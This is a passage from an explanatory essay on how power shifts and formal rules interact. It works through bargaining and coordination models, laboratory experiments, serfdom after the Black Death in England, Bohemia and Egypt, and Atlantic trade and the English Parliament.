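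Slow shifts of power can also cause war because small changes add up, as the political scientist Colin Krainin has argued. Suppose two sides divide 1 unit in every period forever, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. War costs each side 1. The declining side would win a war now with probability 0.8, so war is worth 7 to it. The rising side's chance of winning grows by 0.1 each period. After one period, the rising side could guarantee itself 2 by fighting, which is worth 1.8 today. Since 7 + 1.8 is less than 10, that change alone would leave room for a deal. After four periods, it could guarantee itself 5, which is worth 3.3 today. Since 7 + 3.3 is more than 10, no deal can give both sides what they could get by fighting, so the declining side fights at the start.

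Powell's condition is therefore enough to cause conflict, but conflict can occur without it. Whether conflict occurs also depends on the total shift of power that the declining side expects and on how much that side values the distant future.

### Giving up future strength

In all these examples, the rising side would be better off if it could stop itself from becoming too strong. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why it does not do so. In his two-period model, the sides can also negotiate over how to divide resources such as weapons, which determine who would win a war but have no other value. War then never happens, however large or fast the original shift would have been.

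In the two-period example, the rising side could hand over enough weapons to keep the declining side's chance of winning at 0.6. The declining side would get 1 today and 0.5 in the second period, the same as from war. The rising side would get 0.5 instead of 0.3. It would no longer have to promise to be generous, because it would not be strong enough to take more.

States sometimes limit their own strength in this way. In 1817 the United States and Britain agreed to the Rush–Bagot demilitarisation, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting intermediate-range nuclear forces. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres along the whole German border. War began within days, but the withdrawal was a unilateral gesture, not the full bargain that Chadefaux models.

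Chadefaux identifies several reasons why such bargains can fail. One side may care more about the future than the other, a third party may be involved, or domestic politics may make concessions too difficult. It can also be hard to separate power from other things a state values. A country can scrap a missile with little harm to its people, but it cannot give up economic growth so easily, and growth may be the reason its power is rising.

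The model also does not show whether the concession would last, because it ends after two periods and a side that gives up weapons has no time to rebuild them. Chadefaux cites the demilitarisation of the Rhineland in 1919 as an example of states negotiating over power, but Germany sent troops back in 1936. An arms limit solves the commitment problem only if rebuilding is slow or the other side can respond in time.

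Chadefaux treats the vote as a concession of power too. The elite gives up control of taxation while it is under threat, so that it cannot withdraw its concessions once the threat has gone. As with weapons, this works only as long as the elite cannot easily regain that control.

### Laboratory tests

It is hard to measure how much real leaders care about the future, so Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested Fearon's model on students and paid them according to their results. In every round, each pair had a resource worth 1 point, or one dollar, to divide. Player A proposed a division and player B accepted or rejected it. A rejection cost both players 0.2 points and started a lottery, whose winner received the whole resource in every round until the game ended. Both players knew that A's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from the second round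 on.

Tingley varied only the chance that the game would continue after each round. In Fearon's model, B rejects any first offer when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where δ is the chance of continuing, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is B's cost of fighting. With Tingley's numbers, the two sides of this condition are equal when δ is 0.5. He used 0.3 in one treatment, where B should accept an offer of 0.73, and 0.7 in the other, where B should reject everything. In many other games, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people have more reason to cooperate when they expect to meet again. Here they have less, because B will face a stronger opponent for longer.

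Each treatment had 36 subjects, in three sessions of 12. Subjects played everyone else in their session once, then played them all again. In the second set of games, they rejected 63 percent of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 percent when it was not. The model predicts rates of 100 percent and zero. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is much smaller and not statistically significant at the usual level (one-tailed p = 0.08).

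Some rejections in the short games are consistent with the model, because the average offer was 0.63, well below the 0.73 that B should have demanded. Players rejected 61 percent of all but the lowest offers in the long games and 45 percent in the short ones, a statistically significant difference. The evidence was stronger for offers of 0.7 or more, where the model's predictions for the long and short games differ most. The difference was generally larger in the second set of games than in the first, which suggests that players needed time to understand the problem.

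McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, used a different model, in which open conflict later leaves the two sides in very different positions than a settlement would. Their subjects were also more likely to choose risky conflict as the future became more important.

These experiments support the claim that people may fight now because they care about later rounds. They provide less evidence about power shifts, since A's strength grew by the same amount in both of Tingley's treatments. An experiment would need to vary the size and speed of the shift to test Powell's condition. The rules of the game also fixed A's future strength, so players could not try Chadefaux's solution of giving up some of that strength.

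## Models in which rules bind the strong

A ruler who could defeat any one group of citizens may still lose to several groups that resist together. His de facto power therefore depends partly on what those groups expect of one another, and a formal rule can change what they expect. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem, in which each group wants to resist only if the others will. He argues that limits on a government last when they are self-enforcing, meaning that respecting them is in officials' own interest. He applies this argument to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, among other cases.

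### Law as a signal to resist

Suppose two groups, A and B, each hold 8 units, and a ruler takes 3 from each. A group that resists loses 1 unit, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist.

| | B resists | B submits |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | 7 each | A has 4, B has 5 |
| A submits | A has 5, B has 4 | 5 each |

A prefers to resist if it expects B to resist, because 7 is more than 5, and to submit if it expects B to submit, because 5 is more than 4. Joint resistance and joint submission are therefore both stable with the same ruler, wealth and weapons, so knowing the balance of power is not enough to predict which will happen.

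A will resist if it thinks the chance that B will resist is above one third. Without a rule, A may have little idea of that chance, because one group may regard a levy as theft while the other regards it as an ordinary tax. With a public rule, such as a ban on taxes that an assembly has not approved, both groups know which acts are breaches, and each knows that the other is applying the same test. A ruler who expects joint resistance takes nothing, so each group keeps all 8 units and neither has to resist.

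Small breaches are harder to prevent. If the ruler takes only 1.5 from each group, A must be at least two-thirds sure that B will resist before it resists too. If he takes less than 1, a group loses more by resisting than by giving in, even when resistance succeeds. A ruler may therefore be able to take in several small steps what he could not take at once, unless the groups treat the first step as a sign that more will follow. The example also doesn't determine which rule the groups will coordinate on, so whoever drafts the rule can choose one that suits him.

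Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that law can work in this way without a government to enforce it. In their model, a seller deals with two buyers, who have different private ideas of what counts as cheating. An institution with no power to punish anyone declares which deliveries are wrongful. The seller will avoid wrongful deliveries only if he expects both buyers to boycott him after a wrongful delivery to either of them. The buyer who was not cheated joins the boycott because staying out would show that she no longer finds the law worth supporting. The other buyer would then give up on boycotts too, and the seller would be free to cheat them both.

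Suppose a good costs 4, is worth 10 to the buyer, and has a 1 in 4 chance of arriving worthless if nothing deters the seller. A buyer who joins a boycott gives up an expected gain of 3.5 in that period. If the law condemned everything she regards as cheating, deterrence would bring her an extra 2.5 in every later period, worth 22.5 today at a discount factor of 0.9. She will therefore boycott if the law condemns at least 16 percent of what she regards as cheating and she is sure the other buyer will join. But if the chance of a worthless delivery is only 1 in 20, she will not boycott, because she would give up 5.5 and gain at most 4.5 from deterrence.

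Hadfield and Weingast conclude that law of this kind has to be stable, open, clear and general, because otherwise people could not expect to benefit from supporting it. They acknowledge that they cannot yet explain how to build such an order where none exists.

### When the ruler robs only one group

If the ruler takes 3 from A and leaves B alone, B keeps 8 by standing aside and 7 by helping A resist, so it stands aside. A would keep 4 if it resisted alone and 5 if it submitted, so it submits. A rule that makes the breach obvious doesn't change this. The Fifteenth Amendment made the breach in Mississippi obvious, but Black voters there got no effective help until the federal government intervened.

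Repetition can give B a reason to help. Suppose the groups expect to face the ruler in every future period, with a discount factor of 0.9, and B believes that if it stands aside now, nobody will defend it later. If the ruler then robs both groups in every later period, standing aside is worth 53 to B, made up of 8 now and 45 from later periods. Helping now and keeping the alliance is worth 79, made up of 7 now and 72 later. B would help even if it thought that standing aside carried only a 4 percent risk of being robbed in each later period.

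Cason and Mui (2012) point out in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* that the ruler can use repetition too. He can leave B alone for as long as it stands aside and turn on it if it ever helps A. Standing aside is then worth 80 to B and helping at most 79, so B never helps if it cares only about its own income.

Cason and Mui tested this in a laboratory. A leader could take 6 units from another player. Three of those units were destroyed, and the leader could give 1 of the other 3 to a third player to keep that player from objecting. Repeating the game made leaders less likely to do this, but they still did it at least half the time. They also singled out players who had earlier resisted on someone else's behalf. When Cason and Mui reshuffled the players' labels each period so that leaders couldn't tell who had resisted, the players whom the leader had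 spared became significantly more likely to help.

Robbery fell substantially when the two potential victims could exchange a simple private message about their intentions. The message from the spared player mattered most, and players coordinated resistance better through messages than through the record of past resistance. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each individual with a group and found the same rates of robbery and resistance in the repeated game. Communication could again help. The results support Weingast's claim that people need a signal to resist together, although here the signal was a message from another player rather than a law.

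A law that applies equally to everyone may also help. *The logic of commitment* argues that citizens can commit to upholding an equal law under many political arrangements. If the same rule protects groups A and B, the ruler cannot rob A without weakening B's protection too. If the law treats A as a separate class, B can more safely assume that it will not be robbed next.

### Why losers accept elections

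No outside authority can force a government to leave office after it loses an election. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1991 that parties may do so out of self-interest, because they expect to do better in future elections than in a fight. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, turns the argument into a formula. Let p be a party's chance of winning any election and q its chance of seizing power permanently by force. A fight destroys a share α of what the government controls. Both parties prefer elections if

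(1 − α)q ≤ p ≤ (1 − α)q + α

Below the lower limit, this party would rather fight. Above the upper limit, its rival would.

| Party's chance of winning a fight (q) | Range of p that keeps the peace if fighting destroys 30 percent | Range of p that keeps the peace if fighting destroys 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 to 0.79 | 0.28 to 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 to 0.93 | 0.36 to 0.96 |
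| 1.0 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.40 to 1.00 |

The formula partly supports the claim that institutions follow power, since elections last only if they give each party roughly the share of power that it could win by force. But the range of shares that meets this condition is as wide as the share that fighting destroys, and within that range de jure power determines who governs. If two parties are equally strong and fighting would destroy 30 percent of what is at stake, a new electoral law could raise one party's chance of office from 0.35 to 0.65 without giving either a reason to fight.

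Fearon objects that this account doesn't explain why anyone would use elections. A coin toss would allocate office just as well, and the parties could set its odds to match their military strength. If they dislike risk and can divide the spoils, they would do better to have one party govern and pay the other. He makes a similar objection to Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise, in which a dictator with the median income would choose the same tax rate as the voters. And if citizens can force a ruler to hold elections by threatening revolt, it is not obvious why they don't use the threat to demand better government instead.

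His answer is that citizens don't know enough about one another's situation. In his model, a ruler divides a sum among many citizens and keeps the rest. Protest is costly, and it removes him only if enough people join. If everyone can see the whole division, citizens can agree on what would justify a revolt. If each citizen sees only his own share and small protests go unnoticed, the ruler keeps everything, because a citizen who has received nothing cannot tell whether others have been cheated too.

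Elections solve this problem in two ways. The vote count combines what citizens separately know about the ruler's performance. The election date is also public, so if the ruler cancels the election, everyone learns of the breach at the same time. *Self-Enforcing Democracy (Fearon 2011)*, the published version, adds that known electoral rules help citizens recognise blatant rigging. Elections can also prevent unnecessary revolts. When citizens' incomes depend partly on luck, without elections they would sometimes have to rebel after a bad year just to keep the ruler honest. With elections, a ruler who loses leaves because he expects a revolt if he stays.

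This protection is weaker against partial fraud, which Fearon discusses only informally. Everyone notices a cancelled election, but few people can tell whether officials have added 3 percent to the governing party's vote. Elections also don't rule out the bad outcome in the model, where a ruler can safely cancel an election because citizens expect nobody else to protest.

### Why the powerful leave some rules alone

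A group may be strong enough to change a rule and still decline to, even when it would prefer the new rule. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain that the change could let others decide what happens next. Suppose an elite receives 5 a year under an absolute monarchy. A constitutional monarchy would make the country richer and give the elite 6, but it would also give the middle class the power to introduce democracy, under which the elite would receive 2. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the absolute monarchy is worth 50 to the elite. One year of constitutional monarchy followed by democracy is worth 6 + 18 = 24, so the elite keeps the absolute monarchy. It would accept the reform only if it cared very little about the future, with a discount factor below 0.25.

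The same reasoning can protect weak members of a ruling group. For example, a junta might have three officers with 3, 4 and 5 units of power, where whoever holds a majority of the power, alone or together, can expel the rest. The officers with 4 and 5 could expel the weakest. But the officer with 5 would then have a majority on his own and could expel the officer with 4, so the officer with 4 refuses to join in. The weaker member of every other pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three stay. An outsider might think the officers respected a rule against expulsions, and each officer would have a reason to defend such a rule.

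This argument explains why rules last, whether or not they are good. In the first example, the absolute monarchy survives even though it makes everyone poorer. This result also depends on the elite being unable to stop at a constitutional monarchy. If the elite could introduce one and still block democracy, it would do so.

A ruler may also create a body that can remove him. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers a leader who needs supporters to win power and will be tempted to cheat them afterwards. Supporters who can only complain to the leader have little reason to trust his promises. If they meet as a court that can bring him down, his promises are more credible and he can recruit more people, which helps him gain power. Models that assume an elite can always change its own rules leave out this possibility, because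 they treat the elite's strength as independent of the rules it accepts.

### Rulers who need no help, and legitimacy

All these accounts depend on the strong needing other people's help or fearing their joint resistance. If the ruler in the two-group example becomes able to defeat both groups together, joint resistance leaves each with 4 and submission leaves each with 5. They submit, and a public rule makes no difference. If the strongest officer's power rises from 5 to 8, he has a majority on his own and can expel the other two. Myerson's leader has no use for a court once he can win without supporters. Przeworski's argument can still apply when one party is certain to win a fight, because that party may prefer elections if fighting is destructive enough. When fighting destroys 30 percent, such a party accepts elections if it expects to win at least 70 percent of them. If fighting destroys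 almost nothing, it accepts only elections that it is almost sure to win.

Legitimacy could constrain even a ruler whom nobody can defeat, because someone who accepts a rule as binding may follow it even when they could safely break it. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds for accepting authority: tradition, a leader's personal charisma, and the belief that office-holders were lawfully appointed under valid rules. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart contrasted law with the threat of a gunman, whose victim may be forced to hand over money but has no obligation to do so. In Hart's view, a legal system requires at least its officials to accept its rules as standards for judging their own and each other's conduct.

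A law may constrain a ruler because he accepts that it binds him, or because his soldiers, judges and tax collectors refuse to help him break it. Their refusal constrains him only while he needs them, but his acceptance can outlast that need.

Hadfield and Weingast cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, who found that people are more likely to obey legal rules they believe treat them fairly. They object that such accounts assume this willingness to obey rather than explain it. The willingness can be real even if unexplained, but ordinary people's obedience is weak evidence about rulers, who may have far more to gain from breaking a law.

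Experiments offer some evidence that people will accept a loss to protect others. In an earlier one-round version of their game, Cason and Mui found that non-binding messages modestly reduced robbery, although purely selfish players would have ignored them, and another team replicated the result. But even if everyone knows that the spared player objects to the robbery, both players may submit because each expects the other to. Shared values can therefore make resistance possible, but people may still need a public rule to coordinate them.

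Fearon doubts that a sense of obligation is enough to restrain rulers. He argues that in a bitter contest, almost any faction could persuade itself that it was right to keep the other side out of power. So legitimacy may restrain a party least when it has the most to gain from breaking the rules. To separate the effect of legitimacy from that of fear of resistance, a researcher would need to find a party that could have overturned the rules alone and without much harm to itself, and see whether it obeyed them.

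## Serfdom after the Black Death, compared across regions

The Black Death crossed Europe and the Middle East between 1347 and 1351 and killed so many peasants that lords struggled to replace them. If formal rules follow de facto power, the survivors should have won better legal terms. They did in England, where serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500. But in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, lords gained new legal powers over peasants and kept them until the late eighteenth century. In Egypt, a military elite kept up its demands on the survivors, and farming declined.

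*The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) puts the death toll at 30 to 50 percent of the population of Europe and the Middle East. *Pandemics and Political Development* (Gingerich and Vogler, 2021) gives 30 to 60 percent for Europe. The records are patchy, and a map reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of the Black Death* (2022) has mortality data for only 274 places. Losses varied greatly, with Bremen losing between half and two-thirds of its people and Nuremberg about a tenth.

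This variation makes the plague useful as a natural experiment. Nobody at the time understood the disease, so its severity did not depend on how well a town was governed. Gingerich and Vogler argue that severity was close to random among places equally exposed to trade. The plague left land and buildings intact but made workers scarce, which increased their leverage. Automation might reduce it.

Wages rose after the plague, but Jedwab and colleagues find that the gains lasted only in parts of Europe. In Western Europe they lasted about 250 years. An English building worker's daily wage bought roughly twice as much by the mid-fifteenth century as before the plague. Yearly incomes are less certain, because nobody knows how many days people worked. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf (2019) used annual contracts to avoid this problem, and their figures imply a smaller gain.

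### England: a law that employers broke

English serfs, or villeins, owed their lord labour on his land and needed his permission to leave. They could not sue him in the king's courts over their holdings. When the plague struck, the government acted quickly to stop workers from using their new bargaining power.

In June 1349 the king's council issued the Ordinance of Labourers. It required every able-bodied man or woman under sixty who had no land or trade to live on to work for whoever asked, at pre-plague wages. Anyone who left before their contract ended faced prison. In 1351 Parliament complained that workers were demanding two or three times the old rates and passed the Statute of Labourers. The statute set pay for particular jobs, such as a penny a day for haymaking and threepence for a master carpenter. Workers had to swear twice a year to obey it, and villages had to build stocks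 for those who refused.

Special justices, many of them local landowners, enforced the law vigorously in the 1350s and fined thousands of workers. For a few years villages could use the fines to offset their own taxes, which gave better-off villagers a reason to report their neighbours. Parliament kept tightening the law, which suggests that the earlier measures had not been enough. An act of 1361 allowed the branding of runaway labourers, and one of 1388 required servants who left their district to carry a sealed letter.

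Employers themselves undermined the law. Landlords as a group gained if nobody paid more than the legal wage, but a landlord whose corn was ready to harvest gained by paying more, perhaps in food or as a bonus. Real wages rose little until the mid-1370s, so the law may have worked for a generation, but food was also expensive in those years. When grain prices fell, real wages rose, even though the law was still in force.

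In 1381 a poll tax of a shilling a head set off a revolt in Essex and Kent. Rebels burned manorial records, entered London and killed the chancellor and the treasurer. At Mile End on 14 June, the fourteen-year-old Richard II promised to end villeinage and limit rents to fourpence an acre, and his clerks wrote out charters of freedom. The next day the mayor's party killed the rebel leader Wat Tyler. By early July the king had withdrawn the charters, and Parliament later confirmed his decision. The king had no reason to keep his promise once the threat had passed, which is the commitment problem in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise.

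Villeinage then declined without an act of Parliament abolishing it. Villeins who disliked their terms left, often illegally, and took empty holdings from other lords who needed tenants and asked few questions. To keep the rest, lords accepted money rents instead of labour and leased out the land they had farmed themselves. Villein holdings gradually became copyholds, which tenants held by a written copy of the manor court's record. Few villeins remained by 1500, although lawyers were still arguing about villein status in the early seventeenth century.

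The English case supports the claim that formal rules need de facto power behind them. Landowners controlled Parliament and the local courts and wrote the law they wanted, but they could not make it last. The peasants' open revolt failed, and their most effective power was the ability to leave. A family could leave without waiting for its neighbours, while the lords had a collective action problem in stopping it, because each could gain by taking in another lord's runaways.

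### Bohemia: a law that lords could enforce

Bohemian peasants were already doing forced labour by 1350, as Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) recount in *Was Domar Right?*. Over the next fifty years lords demanded more of it and turned occasional duties into regular ones. The nobility's victory in the Hussite Wars in the 1430s increased forced labour again. Between 1450 and 1500, crown and parliament passed laws that entitled lords to more labour and let them restrict migration. This tightening happened across much of eastern and central Europe, and historians call it the second serfdom.

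After 1550 many lords expanded the land they farmed themselves and opened breweries, ironworks, fish farms and textile works, which gave them more uses for forced labour. Their demands for labour rose sharply again during the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648). Serfs revolted in 1680, and the state helped the lords suppress them. Emperor Joseph II formally abolished serfdom in 1781, but peasants still owed labour until 1848.

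Bohemian lords wanted much the same restrictions as English employers, but the Bohemian lords could enforce them. A serf needed his lord's consent even to move to another village on the same estate. To leave for temporary work, he might have to pay a fee or find a replacement. If he fled, the state obliged other lords to send him back, and his own lord could punish the relatives he left behind. His neighbours also had a reason to report him, because the lord held the whole village responsible for its labour and they would have to do the missing serf's share.

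The Habsburg rulers competed with the lords for the serfs' money and labour, so they sometimes tried to limit what lords could take. But they depended on the lords to collect taxes and supply recruits, and until the last decades before 1781 they had almost no power inside the estates. They also helped the lords with their collective action problem by enforcing rules that barred lords from competing for serfs.

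### Egypt: scarce peasants and a united elite

Egypt's rulers, the Mamluks, were soldiers whom the regime had bought abroad as slaves, trained and usually freed. Many lived in Cairo on revenue from villages that the sultan assigned to them. He could reassign a village at any time, so its holder had little reason to look after its dikes or its people.

In *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005), Stuart Borsch argues that this system made the plague far more damaging. The Mamluks, acting together, pressed the survivors to make up for lost revenue. Peasants fled, and those who stayed were too few to maintain the dikes and canals that spread the Nile flood. Harvests shrank, and in Borsch's figures real wages fell in Egypt while they rose in England. Şevket Pamuk and Maya Shatzmiller (2014) find instead that unskilled workers' wages rose after the plague. Much of this evidence comes from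 towns, so how peasants fared remains uncertain.

In Borsch's account, the Mamluk elite won the contest but lost much of its income. Measuring the Mamluks' power by the revenue they collected would therefore have shown them weakening even while they still controlled the countryside.

### Five explanations

The historian Michael Postan argued that crowding in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries had allowed English lords to demand more from serfs, who had nowhere else to go. The plague reversed this by leaving farms vacant and opening up jobs in towns. Douglass North and Robert Thomas (1973) extended the argument to Western Europe. It fits England well, but it cannot by itself explain why Bohemian lords demanded more labour in the decades after the plague.

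The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that bondage is more attractive to lords when land is abundant and labour is scarce. Suppose land is so plentiful that each extra family on an estate grows 100 sacks of grain, as much as the families already there. Lords who compete for free families will have to let them keep nearly all of it. If a family needs 40 sacks to live, a lord who can bind it gains 60. If the estate is instead so crowded that an extra family adds only 40 sacks, although the average is still 100, free families will work for 40. The lord then keeps an average of 60 from each without using force.

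Domar had Russia in mind, where conquest opened up new land and the law code of 1649 removed the time limit on recovering runaway peasants. Labour scarcity gives lords a motive to impose serfdom, but they also need a government that will help them, and Domar took the government's behaviour as given. England's labour laws show that lords there had the same motive, yet they failed to achieve what they wanted. The historian Marian Małowist described a counterexample in Eastern Europe itself, arguing that lords there responded to low population in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries by offering peasants better terms.

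Robert Brenner (1976) argued that population could not explain serfdom, because the same population loss had opposite results in different places. He attributed the difference to the outcome of struggles between lords and peasants. He held that western villages had built up strong institutions through long conflict, while eastern villages were weaker because lords had directed their settlement. The historian Heide Wunder replied that peasant communities in eastern Germany also had substantial self-government.

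Evidence from Bohemia suggests that village organisation could help either peasants or lords. Villages had their own headmen and elders, and they could sue, appeal and revolt. But lords gave headmen privileges and favours in return for organising the forced labour. Village organisation protected peasants best where they had an old rule to defend. Some villages had been exempt from forced labour since their foundation, and many of these were still exempt centuries later. Klein and colleagues explain that a village could resist a new kind of obligation much more effectively than an increase in an existing one. These exemptions are evidence of de jure power, since they limited lords who could punish almost any individual serf.

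A town helps a serf only if he can get there and earn a living there. In the late eighteenth century, 3 to 4 percent of Bohemians lived in towns of more than 5,000 people, compared with 17 to 19 percent in Western Europe. Most Bohemian towns lay on lords' estates, and townsmen used their privileges to keep rural competitors out. Towns also bought what the lords produced.

Many accounts cite Western demand for Eastern grain as a cause of the second serfdom. This explanation fits Poland and Prussia, which shipped grain through the Baltic, better than Bohemia, where breweries and workshops became important to the lords. Exports also don't always lead to serfdom, since England exported large amounts of wool and cloth while villeinage was disappearing.

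Rulers mattered most where they helped lords cooperate. The English crown passed laws against competition for workers but could not stop employers from breaking them. The Bohemian state had little control over individual estates, but it upheld the framework within which lords returned each other's serfs. So lords did not need a strong state as long as they and officials enforced the same rule.

### Two opposite effects of scarcity

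*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2011) combines Domar's argument with Postan's in one model. A lord decides how much to spend on force, such as guards or friendly courts, and offers a serf a reward if the work succeeds. The serf can accept or run away. If he runs, he gets the value of the life he could have elsewhere (his outside option), minus the harm the lord can inflict as he leaves.

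Labour scarcity has two effects:

- It raises the price of what the serf produces, so his effort is worth more to the lord and force is more profitable.
- It raises wages outside the lord's control, so the serf's outside option improves and the lord uses less force.

The second effect is that a lord uses less force when his serfs have somewhere better to go, although he might be expected to use more. In the model, a better outside option makes effort more expensive for the lord, so he asks for less of it. Force lets him pay a smaller reward each time the work succeeds, so it saves him less when less effort leads to fewer successes.

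The lord chooses the level of force, g, at which χ′(g) = a/η. The serf's effort, a, is measured as the chance that the work succeeds, η is how expensive force is in general, and χ′(g) is the rate at which the cost of force rises as g increases. More effort therefore always goes with more force.

In a worked example, the serf's cost of effort is −ln(1 − a) − a, the lord's cost of force is g²/2, and η is 1.

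| Case | Value of a successful harvest | Serf's outside option | Gap | Force used | Serf's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Scarcity with good outside jobs | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Scarcity with high crop prices and few outside jobs | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.57 | −0.47 |

Landlords use less force when a labor shortage narrows the gap between the value of the harvest and what peasants could earn elsewhere, and more when it widens that gap. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the Black Death narrowed the gap in the West, where peasants could find work in towns. In the East, the gap probably widened, because the population fell while Western demand for grain was strong, and cities were few and weak.

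Force can also reinforce itself, because a runaway may end up with another lord who uses it, which makes running away less attractive. If he has a 50 percent chance of this each time he runs, his outside option falls by the full amount of force that lords typically use. For example, if the outside wage is worth 1 and typical force is 0.5, his outside option is worth 0.5. If his own lord also uses force of 0.5, running away is worth nothing. Laws for returning fugitives are meant to have this effect. In Bohemia they made it more likely that a runaway serf would end up under a lord again, but in England too many employers preferred to hire runaways for the laws to work.

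Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge an important gap in their model. Each lord chooses his own level of force, and the model takes the cost of force as given. In practice, lords cooperate and use the state to lower that cost, and how they do this is much of what needs explaining.

The model also faces the circularity objection unless somebody measures the outside option and the value of the harvest separately from what happened to serfdom. Klein and colleagues say the records needed to do this across countries do not survive.

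### What a few regions cannot settle

The three regions show that labor scarcity alone did not determine what happened to serfdom, but we cannot tell from them which other causes mattered most, because England and Bohemia differed in their towns, exports, villages and government all at once. Egypt adds another difference, since Mamluks could lose their villages at any time.

It is also unclear whether the plague killed as many people in the East as in the West. Adam Izdebski and colleagues (2022) used ancient pollen to trace how much land people farmed before and after the plague. They found sharp declines in parts of Western Europe but continuity or growth in much of central and eastern Europe. If fewer people died in the East, the regions' different outcomes are less puzzling. Bohemia's main restrictions on peasants also came a century or more after the plague, following a civil war that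 had strengthened the nobility.

Comparing places within one region removes some of these problems. Klein and colleagues used a 1757 tax register that recorded the land, households and forced labour of 5,199 Bohemian villages. They tested whether villages with more land per household, where labour was scarcer, owed more labour to the lord. All the villages were under the same law, and the study allowed for differences between estates.

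Land per household might reflect another influence on forced labour, such as the kind of work a lord needed. The study therefore used land per holding in 1654 as an instrument, counting holdings that the Thirty Years War had emptied. Migration controls and rules against dividing farms kept these ratios fairly stable over the following century.

In villages with very little land per household, 10 percent more land led to almost 4 percent more forced human labour. The effect shrank as land per household rose and disappeared at about 17 hectares. About 95 percent of villages had less land than that. When the study also counted the work of draft animals, the same increase in land led to over 10 percent more forced labour in the villages with the least land, and the effect persisted at higher levels of land per household. This may be because a lord could notice a missing plough team more easily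 than a missing worker.

Nearby towns did not weaken serfdom in these data. A 10 percent increase in access to the larger seigneurial towns outside the estate was associated with nearly 3 percent more forced human labour, although Klein and colleagues do not claim that the towns caused it. An earlier paper by Klein and Ogilvie on 11,349 villages also found that labour scarcity increased forced labour overall.

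These results support Domar's argument in places where lords already have the power to bind peasants. They cannot show how lords get that power, because every village had the same legal system. A lasting feature of a village, such as poor soil, could also distort the estimate if it affected both land per household in 1654 and forced labour in 1757.

Other studies find both effects of labour scarcity. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that employers in nineteenth-century Britain, where workers could still go to prison for breaking a contract, prosecuted more workers when demand for labour rose. Gingerich and Vogler cite another study whose findings fit Postan's argument, and suggest that the size of the shock may explain the difference, with a mild shortage leading lords to tighten control and a severe one making serfdom too difficult to maintain. The Bohemian result partly fits this explanation,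 since the effect of scarcity weakened as scarcity grew but did not clearly reverse.

Gingerich and Vogler tested their idea in German-speaking central Europe, where many small states allowed local differences. Areas with higher plague mortality were more likely to adopt local elections between 1300 and 1500. They had more equal landholding in the late nineteenth century. They also gave fewer votes to the Conservative Party, which opposed democracy, in 1871, and a smaller share of the vote to the Nazis in 1930 and July 1932.

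Gingerich and Vogler explain these differences by the earlier decline of serfdom where the plague was worst. But votes and landholding are indirect evidence about forced labour. Also, the regions with the mildest outbreaks were generally those farthest from the centre of the plague, and they may have differed in settlement or in the strength of their nobles before the plague. The early elections are more informative than the Nazi vote because they took place within 150 years of the plague, so other causes had less time to affect them.

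## Atlantic merchants and the English Parliament in statistics and archives

The plague gave English peasants more power by making workers scarce. Three centuries later, long-distance trade made some English merchants rich, and over the same period Parliament gained lasting control over the crown. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) argue in *The Rise of Europe* that the merchants' new wealth helped cause Parliament's gain. In their account, Atlantic trade with the Americas, Africa and Asia enriched merchants outside the king's circle, who then paid for a fight to limit royal power. The limits they won made property safer and encouraged growth. This happened only where the crown did not already control the trade. Spain and Portugal took part in the same trade, but their monarchs kept most of the early profits and stayed as powerful as before.

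### The comparison across countries

The study covers 24 European countries at eight dates between 1300 and 1850. Its main measure of prosperity is the share of people living in towns of at least 5,000. It also uses estimates of GDP per head, which Acemoglu and colleagues describe as little better than educated guesses before 1820. They score limits on rulers from 1, where nothing regularly limits what the ruler does, to 7, where bodies such as a parliament have at least as much effective authority as the ruler.

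The study counts Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain as Atlantic traders. In 1500, 10.1 percent of their people lived in towns, compared with 11.4 percent in the rest of Western Europe. By 1850 the figures were 24.5 and 17 percent. After allowing for lasting differences between countries and changes common to all, the study finds that the share of people living in towns rose by about 8.5 percentage points more in the Atlantic traders. Leaving out Britain roughly halves the estimate.

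Countries that were going to grow anyway might have been the ones that took up Atlantic trade. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that the five traders had not been growing faster before 1500, when there was very little Atlantic trade, and that the results are similar when they replace actual trade with the length of a country's Atlantic coast relative to its area, which growth cannot change. Atlantic ports grew about 120 percent more than other cities by 1800, while Mediterranean ports grew no faster than inland cities. Religion doesn't explain the pattern. In a 2003 draft of *The Rise of Europe*, being Protestant was associated with 4.5 percentage points more urban growth, and being an Atlantic trader with 8.4.

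A long coast could still affect politics in other ways. For example, a king whose country is hard to invade has less reason to keep a large army, which he could also use against his parliament.

These results concern growth, but the claim about power depends on whether limits on rulers grew too. The table shows how much more the score rose from its 1300–1400 level in the five traders than elsewhere. The last column uses the coastline estimates to make the comparison between a country with as much Atlantic coast for its size as the Netherlands and one with none.

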